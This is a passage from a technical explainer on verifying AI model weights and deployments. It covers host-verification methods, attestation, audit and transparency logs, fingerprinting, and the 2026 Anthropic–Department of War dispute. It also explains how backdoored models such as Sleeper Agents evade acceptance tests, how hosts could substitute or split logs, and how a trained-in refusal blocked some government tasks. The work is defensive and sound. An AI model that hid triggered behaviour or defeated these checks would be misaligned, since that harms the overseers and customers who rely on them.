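The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed. A checker with the same weights, settings and seed can recalculate the totals and see which token the host should have chosen. Suppose the checker gets 8.31 for "river" and 8.30 for "stream", but the host chose "stream". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious, and so would many smaller gaps.

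Honest hosts chose the same token as the checker more than 98% of the time. On the scale TrojAI used, where 1.0 is perfect, the method scored 0.999 after 300 tokens when the host of a 30-billion-parameter model had quantized the weights to 4 bits. When the host had only compressed the model's temporary memory of the conversation to 8 bits, the method scored 0.92 after 300 tokens and 0.998 after 3,000. A second method, which compares compressed internal values as TOPLOC does, needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

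When the temperature is zero, there is no noise, so the checker doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five public services offering a small Llama model. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's were close to an 8-bit version, as each had advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat template, which may explain much of the difference. A dishonest host could also pass this test by running the advertised model only when the temperature is zero.

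Customers can't run these checks on a closed model like the one in the example, because they don't have the weights. The developer could open an ordinary account with the cloud host, send realistic prompts and check the answers, as long as the host lets customers choose the seed.

### Proofs and attestation

Cryptography could in principle let a host prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. The main obstacle is computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Others are faster, but *TensorCommitments* (2026) still puts the computing time at minutes per query.

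Proving only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a 70-billion-parameter model's work into 163 pieces and proves five of them, three chosen at random. The host must first commit to all its intermediate results. A single false piece has about a 2% chance of being among those checked, so a host that cheated the same way every time would probably get caught within a few hundred answers. But the proof applies to a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic, and can't show that this version behaves like the original.

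*IMMACULATE* (2026) also relies on repeated random checks. For the quantized models it tested, checking a single request had as little as a 1.3% chance of detecting the quantization. At that rate, checking about 230 requests would give a 95% chance of detecting it.

Hardware attestation is more practical today. A TEE can sign a statement that includes the hash of the weights it has loaded, and a customer can compare this with the hash the developer published, without needing the weights. For a 4-bit copy, the customer also needs one of the types of conversion evidence described earlier.

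The attestation has to cover the template and the serving software too, or the host could add hidden instructions. It must also be tied to the answers, because a host could attest one machine and answer from another. Sharif's draft standard would link a signing key to the hash of the deployed weights and use that key to sign every answer. But without evidence from the hardware, the signature shows only what the host claims to be running. TEE.fail showed that a host willing to physically open its own servers might be able to forge that evidence.

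### How the methods compare

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost per check | Smallest change detected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | Under $1 | 8-bit quantization, though not reliably |
| Miao and colleagues | Access to a trusted API | 0.3 to 4.8 cents | A different model from the same family |
| Mei and colleagues | A copy of the model to score the text | Cents and a few GPU-minutes | Substitution in 10% of requests |
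| TOPLOC | The weights and a record from the host | One fast rerun | A few words added to the prompt |
| Token-DiFR | The weights and the seed | One fast rerun | 8-bit compression of temporary memory |
| Hardware attestation | The correct hashes and the chip maker's certificates | Almost nothing for the checker, some lost speed for the host | One bit, by design |

Attestation is probably the best option for the cloud host's customers, if the host offers it. The developer can add its own Token-DiFR checks, which would also catch bugs in the approved software that attestation misses.

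### Why a rare backdoor escapes

Testing a host's answers works best when the substitution affects many of them. If one question in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, the formula above shows that a tester would need to ask about 3 million typical questions for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor's effect. A secret trigger might never come up in such questions.

Tests might still reveal a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning might also change ordinary answers. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training was unrelated to the test questions. A small edit to the weights might not change answers enough to notice, especially if it looks like rounding error. The host could also send only one customer's requests to the altered model, in which case tests from any other account would find nothing.

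Replaying real answers is more promising because the checker doesn't need to know the trigger. If the backdoor changes an answer, Token-DiFR should show that the genuine model would have produced different words, although Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this. TOPLOC could miss the change, because an attacker who cares more about sabotage than saving money could run the real model over the altered text.

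However, the checker can only catch a backdoor by replaying an answer that the backdoor affected. If it replays 1% of answers at random, it has a 1% chance of catching a backdoor used once. A customer with a lot at stake could ask the developer to replay every answer, but would then have to show the developer all its prompts, which the cloud host's separate accounts are meant to keep private.

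## Can the developer alter a model after delivery?

The recipient has reasons to distrust the developer as well. In the running example, the government agency might have three worries as it loads the trillion-parameter model onto its classified network:

- The developer could change the delivered model remotely, or switch it off.
- The developer could train the next version to refuse work that the current one does.
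- The model could already contain a backdoor or a hidden bias when it arrives.

These three fears each need a different defence, though people often treat them as one. All three came up in a 2026 legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself.

### The Department's case against Anthropic

The Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. In March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded its products from the Department's systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes that send challenges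 to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both, winning one case and losing the other.

The Department's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling Anthropic won on 27 August, quotes the memo at length. Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and called it a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might hide biases or backdoors.

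According to the order, nobody disputed that Anthropic only supplied the model to the Department or its main contractor. A deployed model is static, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Department's prompts. Anthropic can make changes only by training a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model on prompts that resemble real work before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.

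Most of these facts came from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the Department, which had strong reason to challenge them, didn't do so and instead changed its own position. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, a second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. The Department eventually said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that it feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

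### Two statutes and two rulings

The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Northern District of California read this to cover covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. It noted that the Department decides when to deploy a new model and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI. The Department's only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The court set aside the designation and also found it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism.

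The other statute is broader. It covers the risk that anyone, not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, including to deny its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department on 25 September. The majority noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once.

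One of those occasions was probably an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the California order describes. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious.

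Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble.

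CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Under this reading, a developer can "manipulate" a product without touching any delivered copy, by training the next model differently. Almost any developer that trains its model to refuse something might meet this definition.

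Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as limited to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In her view, Congress didn't mean to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

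The two courts disagreed less about the statutes than the results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts did disagree about the Department's motive. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any defence work, and that the Department acted only when the company rejected the contract term. The California court gave more weight to signs that the stated reason was a pretext. The memo came after Hegseth had announced the decision, and Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

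Supporters of the Department say that a supplier's openness doesn't solve the practical problem. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. On the other side, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind supported a different reading.

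On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing when it was updated in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the broader statute remains in effect unless a court rules otherwise.

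### Preventing remote changes

An agency that receives a model can largely rule out remote changes by the developer. If the agency's network has no outside connection, the developer can't send it commands. The agency can also pin the hash of every file in the bundle. It should do the same for the serving software, because an update to that software could add hidden instructions to every prompt without changing the weights.

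"Static" means only that the files don't change by themselves. Someone with write access to the agency's servers could still replace a file or edit the weights in memory. The agency's own administrators and contractors, or the host if it uses a commercial cloud, are therefore a greater risk than the developer.

Some of the protections developers want for their weights would revive the fear of a remote shutdown. With hourly key renewal, for example, whoever controls the key service could stop the model within about an hour. A developer that controlled the service still couldn't alter the model this way, but it could no longer say, as Anthropic did, that it is unable to shut the model down. A military recipient would probably insist on running the key service itself or on very long renewal periods, and either would make it harder for the developer to cut off a partner that misused the weights.

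### Testing the next version and keeping the old one

The agency can't stop the developer from training a different model, but it can decide whether to install that model. An acceptance test runs the new version on the agency's own tasks and compares it with the version already in use. If the new version refuses 1% of the tasks that the old one would do, a test with 300 randomly chosen tasks has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one such refusal. For a refusal rate of 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 tasks. It should repeat each task a few times on both versions, since the old one may occasionally refuse too. It should also keep the tasks secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

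Acceptance tests are well suited to detecting unwanted changes such as a refusal to plan military operations, because testers can usually see them in the model's output. A model with a backdoor, by contrast, would behave normally during the test. The tests can still miss a new refusal if it occurs only in rare situations, which may be the ones a military cares about most.

If a new version of the model fails the agency's tests, the agency needs to be able to fall back on the old one. This requires a contract that lets it keep running the old version, and a stored copy of the files, the matching software and any keys. Storing another terabyte costs little. The bigger drawback is that the old model will fall behind newer ones. Keeping it gives the agency time to negotiate or find another supplier, but is probably not a permanent solution.

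The right to keep an old version also conflicts with the expiry dates that guard against replay attacks, because an agency that wants to keep version 1.0 has to override its expiry date. The safest arrangement is probably for the agency to sign its own exception for that version's exact hash, so that its servers accept the old version by the agency's choice rather than because an attacker supplied it.

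These options also matter to the legal dispute, because both statutes allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The Northern District of California found nothing in the record about which measures the Department had considered. It added that the Department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, with Anthropic's help. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

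### Behaviour that was there on delivery

Isolation and pinned hashes don't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it. Such a model could appear to change after delivery. An agency running the *Sleeper Agents* model whose trigger was the year 2024 might have noticed the model's code output getting worse that January, although every hash still matched. A dishonest developer could influence an isolated model without any connection to it, since a trigger could also arrive in an ordinary document that somebody copied onto the classified network for the model to summarise.

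There is no evidence that Anthropic did anything like this. The Department said it was auditing the company's existing technology, but didn't claim to have found any wrongdoing. It also offered the California court no evidence that its tests would miss a planted vulnerability. It could have made a stronger argument on this point, since research suggests that a tester who doesn't know the trigger often misses a well-made backdoor.

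But that argument applies to every supplier. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, but neither description is specific to Claude.

If tests can't settle what a model contains, the buyer has to rely partly on trust in the developer. This is the best technical argument for the Department, which said it had lost that trust, partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The California court replied that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Department the company had no objection to that use, and that the Department never explained why a supplier that argued openly would turn to secret sabotage.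 Testing the model can't settle how much weight to give each side, because that depends on how much evidence a military should need before it acts on distrust.

The agency can still limit the damage from a hidden behaviour. It could deny the model access to systems it doesn't need and require a person to approve serious actions. For the most important decisions, it could also compare the model's answer with that of a second model from an unrelated developer, which is unlikely to have the same trigger. The two models would sometimes disagree for harmless reasons, so people would have to review many false alarms.

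### Models behind an API

The Department's original fear of remote changes would have been reasonable if it had used Claude through Anthropic's own API. The operator of an API can replace the weights, add instructions or change a filter at any time, and the customer may not notice. The California order describes a similar difference between Anthropic's products. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see, and can't affect the model's behaviour.

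| Where the model runs | Who can change or stop it | How the recipient can protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's isolated machines | Recipient's own staff and contractors | Pin the hashes, keep old versions |
| Recipient's machines, with key renewal | The same people, and whoever controls the key service can stop it | Run the key service, or agree long renewal periods |
| Cloud host that shuts the developer out | The host | Ask for attestation of a pinned hash, and a contract to keep old versions |
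| Developer's API | The developer | Repeat tests regularly, and ask for notice of changes |

An API customer can often request a particular dated version, but has no files to hash and must trust the operator to serve it. The customer can run the same private tests every day to look for sudden changes, but the tests will miss small or rare ones. When the operator retires the old version, the customer must move to a new one or stop using the service. But central control lets the operator fix a dangerous flaw for every customer at once, while an isolated agency stays exposed until somebody brings in the new files.

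## What should an audit log record, and when can it be trusted?

A hash can show that a copy of the model is genuine, but not how many other copies exist, who made them or where they went. To answer those questions, the developer and its partners need an audit log, a list of what people and programs did with the files. These are the main events to record:

| Event | Details to record | What they help to establish |
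|---|---|---|
| Creation | The training job that produced the checkpoint | Whether the file came from the developer's own training |
| Signing | The key or certificate used | Whether anyone signed something that wasn't a planned release |
| Copying | Where the copy came from and where it went | How many copies exist |
| Decryption | The machine and software that received the key | Who could read the weights |
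| Loading | The hash calculated at the time | Which version is running |
| Conversion | The hashes before and after, and the settings | Which signed model a compressed file came from |
| Deletion | The copy deleted and who confirmed it | Which copies should no longer exist |

Every entry also needs the hash of the file or manifest, the person or service responsible, the machine, any approval, the time and the destination. The hash is essential when organisations compare logs, because they may use different names for the same model. The US government's general catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, specifies a similar set of fields, plus the outcome of the event. Failed attempts are worth recording because a thief may need several tries.

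*AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, requires AI services to be able to log all administrative events and forbids them from putting passwords or encryption keys in the log. If the log contained the encryption key for the weights, a thief who gained access to the log could steal the key.

### Comparing two organisations' logs

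Suppose the developer in the running example sends its model to the cloud host, the evaluator and the agency. The table combines entries from all four organisations' logs, and every entry has the same manifest hash.

| Time | Whose log | Event | Person or service | Approval | Destination or machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | Developer | Sent | Release service | Two managers | Cloud host, Virginia |
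| 2 March, 11:30 | Developer | Sent | Release service | Two managers | Evaluator, London |
| 3 March, 14:00 | Developer | Sent on disk | Courier | Two managers | Agency |
| 2 March, 10:05 | Cloud host | Loaded | Serving program | Operations lead | Virginia, server 12 |
| 2 March, 16:20 | Evaluator | Loaded | Test engineer | Test lead | London, server 3 |
| 4 March, 09:15 | Agency | Loaded | Administrator | Security officer | Agency, server 1 |
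| 9 March, 02:40 | Cloud host | Loaded | Serving program | None | Frankfurt, server 7 |

The developer's log shows three approved deliveries. The host's log shows two of its own data centres loading a model that the host is allowed to run. Apart from the missing approval, neither log looks alarming alone, but comparing them shows that four sites loaded the model and the developer sent it to only three of them, with no delivery to Frankfurt.

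There may be an innocent explanation, such as an engineer copying the files from Virginia because the host needed more capacity. In that case, the host should be able to produce a log entry for the copy. If it can't, somebody moved a terabyte of weights without leaving a record, and both companies need to find out who.

The comparison would be harder if Frankfurt had loaded a 4-bit version, because its hash wouldn't match anything the developer sent. The host's log entry for the conversion would link that hash to the original weights. Without that entry, the developer should ask about the unknown hash rather than assume it belongs to another model.

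A dishonest host could leave the Frankfurt entry out of the log. The omission is harder to hide if the developer delivers the weights encrypted and a separate key broker unlocks them, since the broker's log would include a request from Frankfurt. However, the broker would have no record of a copy that was already decrypted when Frankfurt received it.

The same kind of comparison works inside one company. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to get a complete inventory of the models a developer made or changed, then check it against the records of training jobs and deployments. A model that appears in the deployment records but not in the inventory needs an explanation. The guidelines call for an independent audit at least once a year, which may be enough to find badly kept records but is far too infrequent to catch a thief.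 Comparing delivery and loading entries automatically every day would take less work than an audit.

### Why an ordinary log is weak evidence

Most logs are ordinary files or databases that the system's administrator can edit. An administrator who copied the weights, or a thief who did so with a stolen administrator login, could delete the entry for the copy. The log would then look as if nothing had happened.

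The simplest improvement is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that the same people don't control. M3AAWG recommends allowing at least two remote destinations for logs, and requires a secure connection to them. A thief who took over the serving machine could stop it from sending new entries but couldn't remove those already sent. Numbering the entries and sending one every few minutes, even when nothing has happened, would make missing entries noticeable. This still relies on trusting the people who run the separate system.

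Chaining the entries with hashes makes later edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entry *n*)

If somebody changes entry 500 in a hash-chained log, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But an administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate those hashes, which takes a computer seconds. Other people can detect this only if they have kept one of the later hashes from the original chain. If the developer emails the latest hash to its partners every evening, any subsequent change to that day's entries will produce a hash that doesn't match the one they received.

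Checking a chain is slow, though. To confirm that entry 500 is in a log of one million entries, a partner holding only the latest hash would have to go through the 999,500 entries that follow it.

### Proving that an entry is there and nothing has changed

A transparency log solves this by arranging the entries in a Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for checking parts of a file. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and the tree's root hash. Anyone with a checkpoint can ask for two kinds of proof.

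An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. It contains one hash for each level of the tree, so the proof for a log of eight entries has three hashes. For a log of one million entries, just under 2²⁰, it has about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a partner saved the root of the log when it had four entries, and it now has eight. The new root should be

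new root = H(old root ‖ hash of entries 5 to 8)

The operator sends the hash of entries 5 to 8. The partner combines it with the old root it saved and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2, the first half of the tree would have a different hash, and the operator couldn't find any value to send that would pass the partner's check. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the method is the same.

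In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds such a log to a service that looks up people's encryption keys, using fewer than 500 lines of code. Google runs a larger one, the checksum database for the programming language Go, which records the name, version and hash of every software package that Google's download service handles. Go's standard download command refuses a package unless it gets a valid inclusion proof.

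A recipient of weights could apply the same rule. Suppose a thief steals the developer's signing key, signs an altered model and sends it to the agency. If the agency accepts only models with an inclusion proof, the thief has to put the altered model's hash in the log. The developer can then find an entry for a release it never made.

However, somebody has to look for that entry. Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody has tried to restore. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) likewise describes these logs as a way to detect problems so that users can respond. The agency might run the altered model for days before the developer noticed the entry, and somebody would then have to carry the warning to the agency's isolated network.

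An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is the latest one. Version 1.0 of a model remains in the log after version 1.1 appears, so an attacker can send users the old version with a valid proof. Valsorda and others are working on an index that would make it possible to prove which entry in a log is newest, and they expect it to be ready for use by the end of 2026.

### Showing different logs to different readers

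A dishonest operator could show different logs to different parties, which security researchers call a split view. The agency would see a log that contains the altered model, and the developer would see one that doesn't. Each log would be internally consistent and every proof would be valid, so the developer could monitor its version forever without finding the false entry.

The agency and the developer could detect it by comparing checkpoints, but they may have no convenient way to do so. Witnesses, which are outside organisations that store the last checkpoint they saw from a log, do the comparison for them. When the operator produces a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new checkpoint extends the old one. Recipients reject checkpoints without enough witness signatures. A witness stores only one checkpoint per log, so it costs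 very little to run.

Valsorda's service uses three witnesses and requires signatures from two. An operator would need four signatures to get two conflicting checkpoints accepted, so at least one of the three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If a log required only three signatures out of ten, the operator could show one version to three witnesses and another to three more. Valsorda notes that such a log's monitors would need signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight shares at least one witness with any group of three.

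This reasoning requires every witness in the overlap to be honest. One of the three witnesses in Valsorda's example belongs to Valsorda's organisation, which also operates the log. If that organisation were dishonest, its witness could sign both versions, and each version would need only one more signature, from a witness that had not received the other version. The example is a demonstration that uses a witness list meant for testing, and there is no reason to suspect its operator. But a developer that runs its own log shouldn't count its own witness. It could instead require signatures from all the witnesses, although recipients would then have to reject new checkpoints whenever one of them was offline.

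Public witnesses are still at an early stage. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 trusted custodians are running small devices built for witnessing. But one Google team, TrustFabric, is behind the network, and the article acknowledges that the network needs more independent organisations. Another Transparency.dev page lists the team's testing and staging witnesses but says the production version is still in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes another operator in the same position.

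For private deliveries, the developer's partners, the cloud host and the evaluator, could act as witnesses for its log. They already have a reason to check that the developer isn't showing them different histories. A consistency proof consists only of hashes, so they could check it without seeing the entries, but they couldn't tell whether an entry is true.

### Systems in use

The log most relevant to model signing today is Rekor, which Sigstore runs. Around October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version meant to be cheaper to run and simpler to maintain. Sigstore intended to make version 2 the default but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service "for the foreseeable future". Moving to version 2 would break some existing software, as will a later move to quantum-resistant signatures. Keeping version 1 for now may therefore spare users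 one of the two disruptions.

The delay matters because version 1 can be very hard to monitor. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes this problem for AICR, one of the company's software projects. Its developers wanted to detect signatures made under the project's release identity that didn't come from a real release. Version 1 couldn't be searched for that kind of identity, so they would have had to read every entry, and their scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 lets readers download entries in batches of 256, which is about 100 times faster, so a single program can keep up.

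NVIDIA's project therefore chose version 2 for itself. A developer that signs models through an automated job and uses the default log could have the same problem, because a thief's signature would be public but the developer might never find it. A developer that signs under an email address or a fixed key can probably use version 1's search index, though Sigstore offered the index only as a best-effort service.

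The software that checks proofs can also have flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a bug in one of Sigstore's code libraries. Users could require a signature to appear in several logs, but the library counted entries without checking that they came from different logs. One compromised log could therefore meet the requirement alone. Version 1.2.0 fixed the bug.

Rekor records signatures, while the IETF has developed a broader design called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), which became a proposed standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. An organisation signs a statement about a product, such as a test result, a release approval or a deployment record. The log operator checks the signature, applies its published policy, adds the statement to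 the log and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof. The policy must also be in the log, so the operator can't quietly loosen it.

Anyone with the log's public key can check a receipt without going online, which would suit the agency's isolated network. SCITT was written for ordinary software, but its design also allows developers to use it for weights. It may take time to spread. According to IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), the architecture doesn't define how programs should communicate with a log, and the document that does was still a draft in May.

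Apple has gone furthest in making a log part of a running AI service. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system Apple designed in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records measurements of all the code on its servers in a transparency log and publishes the software within 90 days. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple therefore can't secretly give one server a version that copies users' data, because devices won't send that server anything.

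In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Google's servers, with NVIDIA GPUs. Apple now keeps a second append-only record, which lists every piece of Google hardware in the service, to make it harder to add a compromised machine undetected. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

A developer could adapt this design to protect weights. The key broker would release the key only to programs that run on machines in a similar hardware list and whose measurements are in a log that the partners can also read. The partners could then see every program the developer had approved, including any that might copy their prompts.

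### Confidentiality and retention

A detailed delivery log is sensitive because it shows who the developer's customers are, where the weights are and when the developer plans to release a model. The cloud host won't want its competitors to see which data centres it uses, and the agency may not be allowed to say that it has the model.

SCITT lets an organisation log the hash of a statement and keep the statement itself private. This works poorly for short statements, which others may be able to guess. If the developer logged the hash of each customer's name, a competitor could hash a list of likely customers and look for matches. Valsorda's service solved this problem for email addresses with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can calculate but that others can check. For a delivery log, the developer could instead add a long random number to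 each entry before hashing it, and give the number only to the people allowed to check that entry.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that the pattern of entries could still reveal the order in which an organisation built, signed and uploaded its products. A burst of entries late at night might suggest an urgent fix.

The agency could keep its entire log on its own network and give the developer only a signed checkpoint each month. The developer would learn the number of entries but not their contents. In a dispute, an auditor with the right clearance could compare the full log with the developer's deliveries and use the checkpoints to check whether the agency had later rewritten any entries they covered.

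Each organisation mostly decides how long to keep log entries, since SP 800-53 requires a retention period but doesn't set its length. RAND found that most advanced attackers stay in a system for years before anyone notices, so 90 days would be a poor choice. One million entries of 500 bytes each take up 500 MB, so storage space is little reason to delete them. Several years seems a sensible minimum, or longer if the model is still in use.

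Privacy is a better reason to delete log entries, since they name employees. An append-only log can't remove an entry, but it can store only a hash of the record, while the record itself, including the name, stays in an ordinary database where the organisation can delete it later. Valsorda points out that losing the original record then looks exactly the same as hiding it. The developer and its partners should therefore agree on deletion dates in advance, so that a missing record from last month counts as suspicious and one from ten years ago doesn't.

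### What logs miss

A log contains only what some program or person reported. Once a server has decrypted the weights, malicious software running on it can copy them from memory without using the tools that write log entries. The last entry would be a normal, approved load. A limit on outgoing data, or a separate record of network traffic, is more likely to reveal such theft.

Physical theft may leave even less evidence in the log. The log might show only a disk failure if somebody pulls a disk out of a server, and nothing if somebody attaches a device that reads the memory, as in the TEE.fail attack. The organisation needs cameras, seals and regular equipment counts to detect these thefts.

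An authorised person can also write a false entry. When the evaluator finishes its tests, an employee could record that the files have been deleted but take a copy home. The entry would be properly signed, and the log would preserve it. Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement proves only who made it, and that organisations can choose to register some statements and withhold others. Requiring a second person to confirm each deletion would help, but no entry can prove that another copy doesn't exist.

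CoSAI argues that signed claims are still valuable because a signature ties a false claim to the person or organisation that made it, so others can stop trusting that source. This is a reasonable deterrent for a company that wants to keep its customers, but a weaker one for an employee who is about to leave the country or a thief using someone else's login.

Finally, alerts help only if staff read them. M3AAWG recommends automatic alerts for unusual activity, but these can easily become too numerous. Suppose 40 of the cloud host's servers restart each day and each reads all 250 weight files. That produces 10,000 log entries a day, and an alert that wrongly flags 1% of them would go off 100 times a day. Staff would probably start ignoring it within a week. An alert for any site that loads the model without a matching delivery would go off much less often, and it would have caught the copy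 in Frankfurt.

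## Can harm be traced back to a compromised copy?

Suppose a clinic uses the trillion-parameter model through the cloud host to draft prescriptions. One draft gives ten times the right dose, and the mistake injures a patient. If the clinic suspects tampering, it has to find out which copy of the model wrote the draft, whether somebody had altered that copy, and whether the alteration caused the mistake.

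| Question | Evidence needed | Where it often gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy produced the output? | The host's records, or a mark that differs between copies | The host doesn't record which server answered, or the text has no known source |
| Had somebody altered that copy? | The files and memory as they were at the time, and the signed hashes | Staff replace the suspect files, or a restart clears the memory |
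| Did the alteration cause the harm? | The full prompt and settings, and both versions of the model | Nobody saved the prompt, or the user had changed the settings |

Overwriting a tampered copy with a good one is the quickest repair, but it destroys the best evidence of tampering. The host should save the suspect files before fixing anything.

### Marking each recipient's copy

The host's records may show which server answered the clinic, but they don't help if a copy has leaked and an anonymous website is running it. Before sharing the model, the developer can put a distinct mark, called a fingerprint, in each partner's copy so that a leaked copy can be matched to its recipient.

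*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a model to give unusual replies to certain prompts. Each prompt and its reply form one fingerprint. Some earlier methods used random replies, and learning many of these made the model worse. Nasery and colleagues instead choose replies that are uncommon but sensible. They rank the next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The developer can later send the prompts to a suspicious service and count the matching replies, without access to the service's weights.

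If the developer keeps its random choices secret, an unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of giving any particular reply. When *M* prompts produce *m* matches, and *m* is more than a third of *M*, the chance of a false match is at most

exp(−2(*m* − *M*/3)² / *M*)

For 60 matches out of 100, this probability is less than one in a million, so the test can still work after some fingerprints are lost. After ordinary fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 77% of its fingerprints when it started with 1,024, and over 60% when it started with 8,192. The researchers inserted as many as 24,576 without much loss of ability.

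Spare fingerprints are important because using one may reveal it. A service that sees the test prompts can block them or train the model to stop giving the expected replies. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes an attacker who knows half of a model's fingerprints. With enough further training, the attacker removed those completely but didn't reliably remove the others.

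Quantization would probably erase a mark hidden in the last digits of the weights. A reply trained into the model has a better chance of surviving, since a quantized model still answers most prompts as before. The developer should test its fingerprints at the precisions a thief is likely to use.

The best-known leak by a recipient involved a quantized and watermarked copy. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and people noticed that it performed unusually well. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mensch mentioned that the copy was watermarked, but not whether Mistral used the watermark to identify the customer.

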